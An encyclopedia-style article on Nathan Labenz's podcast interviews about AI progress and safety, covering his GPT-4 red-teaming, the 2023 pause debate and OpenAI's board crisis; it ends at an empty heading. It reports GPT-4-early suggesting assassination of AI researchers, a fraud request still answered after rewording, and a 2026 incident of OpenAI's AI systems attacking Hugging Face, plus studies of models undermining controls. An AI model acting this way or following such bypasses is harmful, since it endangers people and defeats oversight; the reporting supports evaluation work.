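# Nathan Labenz's guest podcast interviews on AI progress and safety, 2023 to 2025

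## Who Nathan Labenz is, and his first guest debates in 2023

Nathan Labenz is a software entrepreneur who founded Waymark, a company that makes video advertisements with AI. Since early 2023 he has also hosted The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI that he started with the media entrepreneur Erik Torenberg. Between 2023 and 2025 he was a frequent guest on other people's shows, where he talked about what AI systems could do, how companies tested them, OpenAI's conduct and the risks of more advanced systems. In 2022 OpenAI had given him early access as a customer to GPT-4, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). He then joined OpenAI's red team, the people it asked to look for harmful or unwanted behaviour before the model's release.

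Labenz told Torenberg in *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, the second episode of The Cognitive Revolution, that he had read the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky around 2007. Yudkowsky warned that advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong for humanity, and Labenz found his arguments both compelling and highly speculative. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which is unlikely but serious enough that a few specialists should watch the sky. He did not think he was good enough at mathematics to be a specialist in AI risk, so for years he supported the specialists' work and worked on his company.

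Labenz returned to AI for commercial reasons, through Waymark. Its original product was a browser tool that let customers make a video by filling in a form. Customers found it easy to use but told the company they did not know what to say in the video. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 offered a way to write the script for them. Labenz, then chief executive, cancelled board meetings and put nearly everything else aside for six months while the team learned to use the new models. When the neglected parts of the business needed attention, he handed his post to the chief operating officer and worked on AI full time. He therefore came to his first interviews with the knowledge of a product builder and very heavy user of AI.

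He calls this role "AI scout", meaning someone who tries to know what current systems can do. Torenberg's podcast Moment of Zen billed him as an "AI scout" for two episodes in August 2024. The Cognitive Revolution grew out of the same idea. Labenz wanted guests who were already building with the newest tools, and he hoped to piece together the coming changes from their separate projects. The podcast's name refers to the industrial revolution, in which machines took over the work of muscles; he expected AI to take over cognitive work similarly. Labenz acknowledged that scouting is a better guide to present systems than to future ones, remarking that James Watt could hardly have described the society his steam engine would produce.

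### Torenberg as partner and interviewer

Torenberg was Labenz's co-host and most frequent interviewer. He ran Moment of Zen, a weekly show on technology, business and politics, with Dan Romero and Antonio Garcia Martinez, and he hosted Upstream on his own. The Cognitive Revolution belonged to the same podcast network, Turpentine, and Moment of Zen advertised it as one of the network's biggest shows. Labenz's first two guest debates were on Moment of Zen, in *The AI moment, AI vs crypto* (2023) and *AI open letter debate, "pausers", and what we're all scared of* (2023). By October 2025 Torenberg was at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and he and Labenz discussed the supposed stall in AI progress on the firm's podcast in *Is AI Slowing Down?* (Labenz and Torenberg, 2025). In the transcript, which appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*, Torenberg greets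 Labenz as a longtime podcast partner.

Labenz's two guest appearances on Upstream were both in April 2024. In *What AI Actually Means for the Economy* (Upstream, 2024), he and the economics writer Noah Smith discussed jobs, the social contract and the role of government. Three weeks later he joined Brian Chau, a machine learning engineer, for *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism*. The episode notes (Upstream, 2024) link to Chau's organisation, Alliance for the Future, and to his article on the progress of AI research. The descriptions of these episodes give the subjects but not Labenz's arguments. He and Torenberg also moderated an Upstream debate between Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, and the investor Sam Lessin on how far AI would change the economy.

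Outside Torenberg's shows, Rob Wiblin interviewed him twice for 80,000 Hours, a podcast on pressing global problems. Liron Shapira of the podcast Doom Debates discussed the news with him in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI News Crossover*.

| Date | Show | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2023 | Moment of Zen | Torenberg, Romero, Garcia Martinez | The state of AI; AI against crypto |
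| 1 April 2023 | Moment of Zen | Torenberg | The open letter asking for a pause |
| 4 December 2023 | Moment of Zen | Torenberg, Romero, Garcia Martinez | "Beff Jezos" and effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose movement for developing AI as fast as possible |
| December 2023 | 80,000 Hours | Wiblin | GPT-4 testing and OpenAI's board |
| January 2024 | 80,000 Hours | Wiblin | AI breakthroughs and controversies |
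| 5 April 2024 | Upstream | Torenberg | AI and the economy, with Noah Smith |
| 26 April 2024 | Upstream | Torenberg | AI optimism, with Brian Chau |
| 12 August 2024 | Moment of Zen | Torenberg | Trump, AI and China, with the economist Samuel Hammond |
| 31 August 2024 | Moment of Zen | Torenberg | The AI arms race, with the former White House official Joshua Steinman |
| Spring 2025 | Doom Debates | Shapira | AI news, including GPT-4o's image generation |
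| 14 October 2025 | a16z podcast | Torenberg | Whether AI progress is slowing |

Labenz also republished guest interviews on his own feed, The Cognitive Revolution. Two of them, *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism* (from Consistently Candid) and *Zooming Out on AI* (from The Nick Halaris Show), cover AI safety and China at length.

Torenberg hosted or co-hosted eight of the eleven appearances in the table. He had a commercial interest in Labenz's audience and little reason to embarrass him, so an unchallenged statement on one of these shows deserves less weight than one Labenz had to defend. Labenz's claims were tested best when Torenberg invited someone who disagreed with him.

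### The January debate

The first debate took place two months after ChatGPT's release. The other guests were Amjad Masad of the programming platform Replit and Flo Crivello, then of the software company Teamflow. According to Moment of Zen's notes, Labenz opened by announcing The Cognitive Revolution. The group then discussed AI for about an hour and a quarter before moving to crypto, where the exchanges became heated. The AI discussion covered whether ChatGPT was a sudden step forward, how AI would affect programming, and whether established companies or startups would capture its value. Masad thought AI was underhyped, and Garcia Martinez was the sceptic. Torenberg recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's second episode that Crivello had called AI overhyped in the short term and underhyped in the medium term.

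One heading in the notes is a prediction that all knowledge work "will be automated in 20 years". It names no speaker, and the notes don't link Labenz to any position, so the prediction shouldn't be credited to him. When The Cognitive Revolution re-released half an hour of the conversation, the description named Masad and Crivello as the special guests and left Labenz out. He took part in the January 2023 conversation mainly as Torenberg's new partner.

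### The pause debate

By the end of March, Labenz had his own argument to make. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 50,000 people had signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted to pause scaling, which means improving models by training them with more computing power and data. They accepted existing systems but wanted time to develop safety standards and oversight and to do further research.

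Torenberg brought together Labenz, Anton Troynikov of the database company Chroma, and Crivello, who by then ran the AI assistant company Lindy. They recorded on 31 March, and the transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*. Labenz was the only one of the three who supported the letter, although he and Crivello gave similar estimates of existential risk. Crivello put it at 5 or 10 per cent, and Labenz put it near 10 per cent, which he called a gut feeling. Troynikov found the takeover scenarios implausible.

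Labenz began with his months of testing GPT-4, which had led him to conclude that it was safe to release, "but really only because it's limited in power". He said it came close to human experts in many fields, but he had seen nothing from it that he would call genius. He was more worried about how well it could be controlled. OpenAI had used the six months between training and release to suppress the most extreme material, yet some harmful requests that he had reported as a red teamer still worked in the public version, with exactly the same wording. He had also asked GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant built on a weaker model, how to kill as many people as possible, and it had suggested a nuclear bomb one time and a gun another. He argued that such crude answers hardly mattered, but that the same willingness to answer would matter in a much more capable model.

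He then turned to three graphs in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. In the first, the model's average error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as training runs grew, so that OpenAI could forecast the result for the full model. The second showed a similar curve for success on programming problems. The third concerned a test of hindsight bias. Someone takes a bet at very favourable odds and loses, and the model must say whether taking the bet was right. The correct answer is yes, because the expected gain was positive. Larger models had done worse on this than smaller ones, until GPT-4 got it almost perfectly right. Labenz inferred that the smooth overall curve was the sum of many separate abilities, each of which might appear abruptly, and that nobody could say which would come next. He thought one more generation might be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which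 OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. (He remembered the wording as "all" such work, a much higher bar, and said that he was unsure of it.)

The third graph is good evidence that particular behaviours are hard to forecast. It is weaker evidence of danger, because it covers only one test and the surprise was an improvement.

Labenz thought a pause would have little downside compared with these risks. Society had barely begun to use GPT-4, and he liked the letter's phrase "AI summer" for a period of enjoying what the labs had already built. Perhaps five organisations could train anything larger within six months, and he expected OpenAI to keep its lead even if it stopped. During the pause, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of models, could do some catching up. If the pause achieved nothing, the labs could resume.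 He wanted the handful of executives concerned to make this choice themselves, without government involvement.

Troynikov raised several objections. He thought the timing was convenient for the leading companies, and that people overrate the safety of doing nothing, since new technology has been humanity's main defence against other dangers. He also argued that the labs that cared about safety would be the ones that agreed to stop, while the rest would carry on. On the extreme scenarios, he and Crivello disagreed about whether intelligence alone is enough to control the physical world. Crivello thought that robots lacked only good software. Troynikov answered that industry depends on many layers of specialised tools, and that an AI in a data centre needs electricity, cooling and maintenance, all of which people can withhold. He was more worried about misuse, because a powerful reasoning system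 could let someone without a doctorate plan a mass killing.

Both opponents complained that twenty years of safety research had produced little, though Troynikov made a partial exception for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Labenz replied, fairly, that researchers could not have studied systems like GPT-4 before anyone had built one. He also doubted Crivello's claim that China would certainly press ahead. He pointed out that the Chinese government had reversed its COVID policy almost overnight and clamped down on its own technology companies, and he argued that a slowdown in the West might make it easier for China to slow down too.

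Labenz had more trouble saying what would end the pause. Crivello said he would want a roadmap from the safety team before stopping any work, and Troynikov said that with one he could probably accept six months. Labenz suggested deploying GPT-4 widely to see what went wrong, and checking whether OpenAI could fix the problems he had reported. These were sensible things to watch, but he named no result from which a lab could conclude that it was safe to continue. Crivello had also warned that "a little pause is never a little pause", citing American airport security as a temporary measure that became permanent. When Torenberg asked where the burden of proof should lie if everyone was so uncertain, Labenz imagined himself running one of the big labs. He said he would not start a larger training run now and would most likely decide to wait again in six months, which strongly supported Crivello's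 warning.

Crivello also gave him the best reply, which was about compute overhang, meaning computing power that exists but is not yet fully used. Capability can jump when someone puts that power to work. During a pause, Nvidia would keep making chips and Microsoft would keep building data centres. When training resumed, the labs could leap straight to the size of model they would have reached anyway, with fewer intermediate systems to learn from. If that is right, a pause can add to the danger by causing the kind of abrupt change that Labenz feared most. He conceded later in the conversation that a pause was "not free", but he was referring to lost benefits, and he never answered the point about overhang. Six months of unused hardware would probably have made a modest difference, and labs could have agreed to scale up again in steps. But the objection becomes more serious the longer a pause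 lasts, and Labenz already expected to want a longer one.

Torenberg's question about the burden of proof was among the most searching of the session. Otherwise he mostly restated the other guests' case, and he closed by joking that a member of the red team was now calling for government control, which Labenz corrected to "voluntary pause." Nobody asked Labenz which of the problems he had reported still existed or how much harm they could do, although much of his case rested on them.

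## Testing GPT-4 and explaining the OpenAI board's decision

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within days. Labenz had kept part of his red-team story private for a year and now thought it might help people understand the board. He recorded it with Torenberg on 21 November, according to The Cognitive Revolution's episode notes, and published a written version titled *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* Six days later he spoke to Wiblin, whose 80,000 Hours episode came out on 22 December and replays about an hour of the conversation with Torenberg. After the replay, Wiblin asked Labenz what followed from the story, but neither host cross-examined him on the story itself.

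### Two months with GPT-4

Labenz got early access to GPT-4 as an OpenAI customer in August 2022. He estimated that OpenAI's revenue that year was only $25 million to $30 million, so a small company that had given useful feedback could be among the first to see a new model. In a customer interview, an OpenAI employee asked whether the model might be useful in knowledge work. Labenz replied that he already preferred it to visiting a doctor. He thought the staff hadn't grasped what they had built, and he asked to join any safety review they were running. They invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

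He put everything else aside and tested the model for two months, by his account for 80 hours a week and without pay. The red team disappointed him. In his essay he counted about 30 members, only half of them active, and he recalled writing half the channel's posts himself for a while. The others had relevant expertise, but most didn't know how to get good results from a language model and so underestimated GPT-4. One reported no improvement over GPT-3. OpenAI's staff gave little guidance and told the testers not to run benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Labenz instead worked through individual benchmark questions by hand, which helped him reach the near-expert rating he later gave GPT-4 in the pause debate.

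This version was GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. Labenz explained that RLHF could produce such a system if people's ratings reward whatever satisfies the user, because the model then learns to satisfy every request, whatever its purpose. He found no request that it would refuse. When he posed as an extremist who wanted to stop AI research, it eventually proposed assassinating leading people in the field and named some of them. Labenz concluded that making a model capable does not make it harmless, which takes separate work.

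Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse all unsafe requests, but Labenz found its refusals unreliable. The staff couldn't reproduce his results at first, which lowered his confidence further. He asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, and what OpenAI would do if it couldn't control a stronger one. They told him they had plans but couldn't discuss them with testers. He thought GPT-4 itself was safe to release, and said so again in the pause debate. But he worried about its successor, because OpenAI seemed to be improving its models much faster than its ability to control them.

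### The board member

Labenz warned the red team's organisers that he felt obliged to tell someone else. By his account, they neither approved nor forbade it. He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to approach a member of OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a GPT-4 demonstration and heard the model was good, but had never used it. The board member was confident of getting access if needed. Labenz was astonished, and urged the board member to try the model and look into the gap between its abilities and OpenAI's control over it.

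Another red teamer Labenz had consulted told OpenAI about these conversations. The organisers called Labenz to an online meeting and removed him from the programme. The board member then wrote that the team had described him as "guilty of indiscretions", and took over the matter from him. Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait.

OpenAI had an arguable reason for removing Labenz, since he had described an unreleased product to outsiders. He answered that he had spoken only to a few trusted people and that OpenAI had given him no other information to act on. His complaint is strongest on this point, because the organisers had a tester with a serious concern and offered him nobody senior to take it to.

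OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports the first half of his story. The company wrote that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and that they used GPT-4-early and versions with unfinished safety measures. When deliberately tested, GPT-4-early could produce encouragement of self-harm, hateful material and content useful for planning attacks. The acknowledgements name Labenz. OpenAI put the number of experts at more than 50, but he left months before the release, so his figure of 30 may also be right. His complaint about the testers' skills also has some indirect support, because OpenAI mentioned in a footnote that the experts had found the base model, before any fine-tuning, hard to use effectively.

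The rest depends on Labenz's word. The technical report doesn't cover how engaged the red team was, why he left it or what the board knew. His essay quotes notes from 2022, but they are about the model's abilities. He told Torenberg that the board member's remark felt tattooed on his brain, but that he had recalled it so often that the memory might be corrupted. He also kept everyone in the story anonymous, which makes his account hard to confirm or contradict.

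Labenz had also seen only part of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI ran several rounds of testing as it added safety measures, and it had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI judged the launch version much safer than GPT-4-early. Labenz later accepted that he had seen an early stage of this work.

### Why he came to trust OpenAI more

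He began to change his mind when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI launched it on GPT-3.5, a weaker model, although it had finished training GPT-4 in August. Labenz ran his old red-team tests on ChatGPT the same day. Users were already finding ways around its refusals, but the refusals held up far better than the ones he had tested earlier. He inferred that OpenAI was testing its safety methods on the weaker model first, and he emailed the team to welcome the approach. He later advised them to tell future red teamers more about their plans, and they replied that they would do some things differently.

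Labenz found more to encourage him in 2023. In January Altman said in an interview that the bad outcome was "lights out for all of us", and Labenz was glad to hear him acknowledge the danger in public. In July OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI and other developers also made commitments to the White House that included independent testing before release, which Labenz had argued for in his red-team report. He also credited Altman with refusing to use competition with China as an excuse to race. In August he wrote to Wiblin that it was hard to imagine "a much better game board" for the arrival of human-level AI, because the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all took the risk of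 extinction seriously. He was less happy with Meta's leaders.

Labenz told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from suspecting negligence to seeing a serious effort, though he added that it might still be inadequate. He had good grounds for this view where he had tested something himself, as with ChatGPT's refusals, but much of his other evidence consisted of statements and promises, and OpenAI broke the most concrete promise. In May 2024 the Superalignment team's leaders, Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received the promised 20 per cent of computing power. Labenz had praised the pledge for creating some accountability because it specified an amount and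 a deadline. Those details made the failure easy to see, but nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the pledge.

#### The case for early release

Labenz did not answer Crivello's point about compute overhang in the pause debate. By August 2023 he thought OpenAI's version of the argument, which had once struck him as self-serving, was more likely right than wrong.

Labenz told Wiblin that AI needs data, computing power and an algorithm. The internet had been producing more data every year, and demand from gamers and cryptocurrency miners had increased the supply of suitable chips. He thought the algorithm was the easy part. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may take fewer than 50 lines of code, and researchers were finding that some older designs could compete with it when trained at a larger scale. He therefore expected someone to find a workable method before long,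 whatever OpenAI kept secret. If secrecy left only the algorithm missing, a large advance in capability might arrive all at once. Gradual releases would let people discover misuse while the systems were still weak. Wiblin largely agreed, and added that the releases had alerted governments and drawn people from law and political science into the subject.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the supply of computing power doesn't depend on what companies release. Wiblin had introduced the topic by saying ChatGPT and GPT-4 had done a lot to increase spending on more capable AI. Some of that money buys chips, so a release meant to reduce an overhang can contribute to a later one. Labenz also still wanted to pause scaling, calling himself "an adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser". Crivello's objection had been to exactly this kind of pause, and Labenz didn't explain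 how he reconciled the two positions.

#### The faults he still saw

One of Labenz's red-team tests, an openly criminal attempt to trick someone out of personal information, had worked on every version of GPT-4 for more than a year. He reported it again after each update. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, refused the original wording but still complied if he asked less bluntly. He asked whether OpenAI could detect such use on a large scale and got no answer.

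He also criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-4 Turbo as an unfinished preview without a full evaluation, for saying too little about how well it could predict a new model's abilities, and for pursuing AGI so single-mindedly. Before November 2023, he had kept quiet about the fraud test, partly to avoid publicising a crime. He admitted that he also hadn't wanted to damage OpenAI's relationship with Waymark, a customer it featured on its website.

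### His theory of Altman's dismissal

Labenz doubted that his complaint had caused the dismissal. He said it had at most planted a seed, and he assumed that other people had raised similar concerns. He thought several directors had gradually lost confidence in Altman because Altman had played things down or let them believe things that weren't quite true, without telling a provable lie. His own example was the board member who hadn't tried GPT-4. He blamed the board member for a lack of curiosity but also thought Altman should have made clear how much the model mattered.

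Labenz supposed that Sutskever, also a director, then changed sides and turned a three-to-three split into a four-to-two majority. The others acted at once in case he changed back, as he soon did. Labenz guessed that a recent research breakthrough had alarmed Sutskever, but had no good explanation for the board's silence afterwards.

In his introduction to the episode, Wiblin said that virtually every party to the dispute insisted it hadn't been about a specific disagreement over safety or strategy, and he acknowledged that Labenz's explanation was in some tension with the reporting. He still thought it plausible that the directors doubted whether OpenAI's leaders were treating their work with enough seriousness or integrity. Labenz favoured a similar reading, which he credited to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that the directors had formed an overall judgement of Altman and had no single offence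 to point to.

Later evidence supports the view that the board gradually lost trust in Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, told The TED AI Show in May 2024 that he had withheld information from the board for years. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. ChatGPT launched only weeks after Labenz met with the board member, so her account makes his description of a poorly informed board more believable.

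The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gave more detail in a book excerpt, which DeepLearning.AI summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to find that he personally owned OpenAI's startup fund.

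Hagey's reporting fits less well with Labenz's theory about Sutskever. Sutskever had begun working with Toner and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to document Altman's conduct, which suggests a longer build-up rather than a sudden fright over a breakthrough. Labenz's theory also did not include Murati.

OpenAI also commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale and published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That finding agrees with Wiblin's caveat and counts against Labenz's belief, stated in his essay, that the largest questions of AI safety had been the directors' main motive. But two of Hagey's incidents are about whether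 Altman told the truth about safety procedures, and a director could lose trust in him over those without objecting to any particular product.

### Staff and outsiders as a check

About 750 employees, more than 95 per cent of the staff, had signed the threat to leave. Labenz concluded that the board could no longer restrain the company, and he told OpenAI's employees that they were now "the last check". They knew more than anyone about the unreleased systems, they could easily find other work, and Altman couldn't force them to stay. Wiblin feared that 95 per cent of them might stay quiet. Labenz replied that the other 5 per cent would be enough. If 35 of roughly 700 employees said there was a real problem, and gave up their jobs or stock options to be heard, he expected the world to listen and governments perhaps to step in.

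The revolt of November 2023 showed that the staff had power, but it gave little reason to think they would use it to push for restraint, since they had used it to bring back their chief executive. Labenz pointed out that they also had a financial interest in saving the company, which was about to let them sell some of their shares.

The nearest test of his figure came in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. Eleven of them came from OpenAI, but only four still worked there, and all four withheld their names. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, and refrain from punishing people who go public after other routes have failed. The letter attracted wide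 attention, but the companies went on developing their models. Labenz had imagined a larger group giving up current jobs over a specific danger, so the letter doesn't refute him. It does suggest that 35 people would be hard to gather, because the first few must take the risk before they know whether anyone will join them.

A dispute in autumn 2026 showed how large that risk could be. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Two had worked on its investigation of an attack by its own AI systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation auditing the incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI accused all three of repeatedly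 breaking its rules on handling information, and didn't connect the dismissals with METR. The three wrote in a joint letter that the affair was making their former colleagues afraid to speak. If Korbak is right, Labenz was too hopeful in 2023 when he expected OpenAI's public commitments to prevent it from again cutting someone off for a controlled escalation.

Outside testers, at least, now work on better terms than Labenz did. *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how OpenAI had widened their work since GPT-4. They tested GPT-5 for deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods, among other things. In November 2026 the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments from inside OpenAI.

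Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six studies whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and use within the company. OpenAI agreed to let the team publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which researchers work on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. In 2022, Labenz couldn't find out whether OpenAI had a workable plan for controlling its models. These assessors can inspect parts of OpenAI's work on this and publish their findings after the company has removed confidential information.

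Their access is still narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but judged that the scheme fell short of Altman's pledge.

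The rule about unapproved employees would matter most in a case like Labenz's, where someone inside the programme has a concern that the managers already know about but won't discuss. In his 2023 essay, he asked governments to make sure that companies couldn't cut off red teams for reporting concerns. The assessors negotiated their rights through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, so they still lack the legal protection he had in mind.

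## What he said AI could do, and whether progress was slowing

Labenz gave his fullest early account of AI's abilities in his two episodes of 80,000 Hours, released in December 2023 and January 2024. He described GPT-4 as "human-level but not human-like". He said it did most tasks better than most people, and often did about as well as doctors or lawyers on routine questions with an established practice. It scored about 87 out of 100 on MMLU, a benchmark of university exam questions in almost every subject, at least seven points ahead of its nearest rivals. He also called it "gullible", a word he took from the business professor Ethan Mollick. People who tried to confuse it usually could, and it sometimes failed at very simple things.

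He cited a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School used 934 difficult cases from a medical journal to test a version of GPT-4 that could read images. The model did better than the human respondents on every type of image except radiology, where it matched them. But it missed some obvious diagnoses, and it did worse when the researchers added images to text that was already highly informative.

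Labenz also thought GPT-4 had almost no original insight. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had connected it to a chemical database and an automated laboratory, where it could make aspirin on request. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that claims on Twitter that AI could now do science were a bit of an overstatement, because the system could carry out known procedures but couldn't come up with a good hypothesis for a new cancer drug.

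Even so, he called GPT-4 a "basecamp" for the final push to superhuman AI. He thought AGI might need one to three more breakthroughs and found it very hard to imagine it needing more. He didn't say what would count as a breakthrough, so the forecast is hard to check. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, came out in 2024 and could count as one. But by October 2025 Labenz was telling listeners of The Cognitive Revolution that developers had repeatedly overcome AI's weaknesses with more scaling and "relatively minor tweaks".

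Labenz usually preferred describing current systems to making forecasts. Wiblin's argument for this was that claims about today's models can be checked at once, while claims about the language models of 2027 are guesses. Labenz's main reason was that most people knew so little about current AI that what they imagined as the future already existed. If they caught up, he expected them to feel more respect for what might come next, and even a little fear. He also distrusted arguments from single examples, because GPT-4 was so uneven that anyone could find a brilliant or a foolish answer to support their case.

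Wiblin warned that people who look only at the present can conclude that AI is harmless because GPT-4 is harmless. Labenz partly avoided this mistake by naming abilities that AI did not yet have but that would matter a great deal if it gained them.

### The thresholds he wanted people to watch

Labenz had already argued in the pause debate that a model's separate abilities can appear abruptly. In the January 2024 episode he picked out several thresholds that he wanted people to watch for:

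- **Deception.** He wanted to know as soon as an AI began deceiving its own user. He had never seen GPT-4 do this as a red teamer, though he knew of some early reports from Apollo Research.
- **Discovery.** Narrow systems had already produced ideas that people hadn't had. AlphaGo had played a famous original move in the board game Go, and AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins. General systems such as GPT-4 had produced almost nothing comparable.
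- **Goals of its own.** Language models seemed to do only what people told them. He wanted researchers to look for consistent motives, and for signs that a model understood its own situation.
- **Long tasks.** He asked how large a goal an AI could pursue alone, and how many setbacks it could overcome. He expected gradual progress here, because AI agents could already do this, though not very well.

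His closest example of a discovery was *Eureka*, a paper from Jim Fan's group at the chip company NVIDIA. The group trained a robotic hand in skills such as twirling a pencil using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and repeats the ones that earn a high score. The hand almost never succeeds at first, so rewarding only success would teach it almost nothing. Experts solve this by writing a reward function, a piece of code that also gives credit for partial progress. Fan's group had GPT-4 write the reward functions, and its versions worked significantly better than the experts'.

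Labenz had been saying that GPT-4 had "no eureka moments", and he now changed this to "precious few". Wiblin called the result "insight-adjacent", which seems about right. GPT-4 had beaten specialists at a narrow kind of programming, where researchers can easily test each attempt by training the hand with it, but it had not found a new scientific idea.

Later in 2024 Labenz made a bolder claim about what models could come to understand. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding" with Robert Wright of Nonzero Newsletter & Podcast*, he and Wright discussed his debate with Martin Casado of a16z. Part of the debate concerned a demonstration by Anthropic. Its researchers had found how their model Claude represented the Golden Gate Bridge internally, and when they strengthened that pattern, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. When asked how to spend $10, for example, it suggested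 driving across and paying the toll.

By Labenz's account, Casado accepted that models contain usable concepts but argued that people had created all of them. Labenz thought models could probably also form concepts that people don't have, especially from data other than text. The bridge example doesn't settle this, since people named the bridge long before Claude existed. Biology would be a better test. Labenz had told Wiblin that training language models on large amounts of DNA and protein data could make them superhuman in that field without any further breakthrough.

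### Whether progress was slowing

Labenz's next long review of the field was for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. *Nathan Labenz on the State of AI and Progress since GPT-4* (2024) came out on 5 December and ran for more than two and a half hours. It covered cheaper models, agents, robotics and how much people were using AI. Inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working out an answer, was discussed for less than eight minutes near the end, but ten months later it was central to his case that progress had continued.

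By January 2025 some news outlets were reporting that scaling had slowed. According to Metacast's *Nathan Labenz on the future of AI scaling* (2025), the podcast AI Summer invited him to explain these reports. He said progress had been a little slower than he expected, and that adoption in particular had lagged. His willingness to say this makes his later optimism more credible.

In October 2025 Labenz and Torenberg returned to the question on the a16z podcast, responding to Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention. As they described his argument, training on much more data had produced the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and then to GPT-4, but the returns had since diminished. He thought GPT-5 was not much better than GPT-4, and that people therefore had less reason to worry about where AI was heading. Newport was also concerned that students were using AI to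 avoid mental effort. Labenz shared this concern and admitted to the same habit when programming, but he said that whether AI is good for people is a separate question from whether it is improving.

He conceded part of Newport's case on scaling. He said scaling laws are not laws of nature, and he didn't know whether they had stopped holding or companies had just found a better use for their computing power. His main evidence was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI had released and then withdrawn. It scored about 65 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, against about 50 per cent for OpenAI's o3 models. GPT-5 scored about the same as o3, which suggested that it was no larger. Labenz agreed with Newport that GPT-5's gains came from post-training, the training that follows a model's first pass through its data.

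GPT-4.5 also cost more than ten times as much to use as GPT-5. Fifteen points on a trivia test is a modest return for that price. The example fits Newport's view of larger models quite well, but it doesn't support his conclusion that AI as a whole had stalled, because companies were making faster progress by other means. Labenz pointed out that GPT-4 could at first read only about 15 pages at a time. By 2025 the best models could read dozens of scientific papers at once and reason about them accurately, which partly made up for knowing fewer facts.

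#### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Labenz blamed much of GPT-5's poor reception on its launch. OpenAI had set very high expectations, partly with an image of the Death Star from Star Wars. It had added a router, software that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. The router was broken on launch day, so every question went to the fast model, and many people got worse answers than o3 had given them.

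He also thought people were comparing GPT-5 with a model only a few months old, because OpenAI had released so many since GPT-4. He considered the full step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though he admitted that no single number could settle it.

Some well-informed people had nevertheless pushed back their forecasts for powerful AI. Labenz repeated Mowshowitz's explanation that GPT-5 had ruled out a surprise breakthrough, which made 2027 less likely but 2030 no less likely. Labenz hadn't changed his own range much. It ran from 2027, the date he attributed to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to 2030, which he attributed to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

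#### Whether GPT-5 broke the trend

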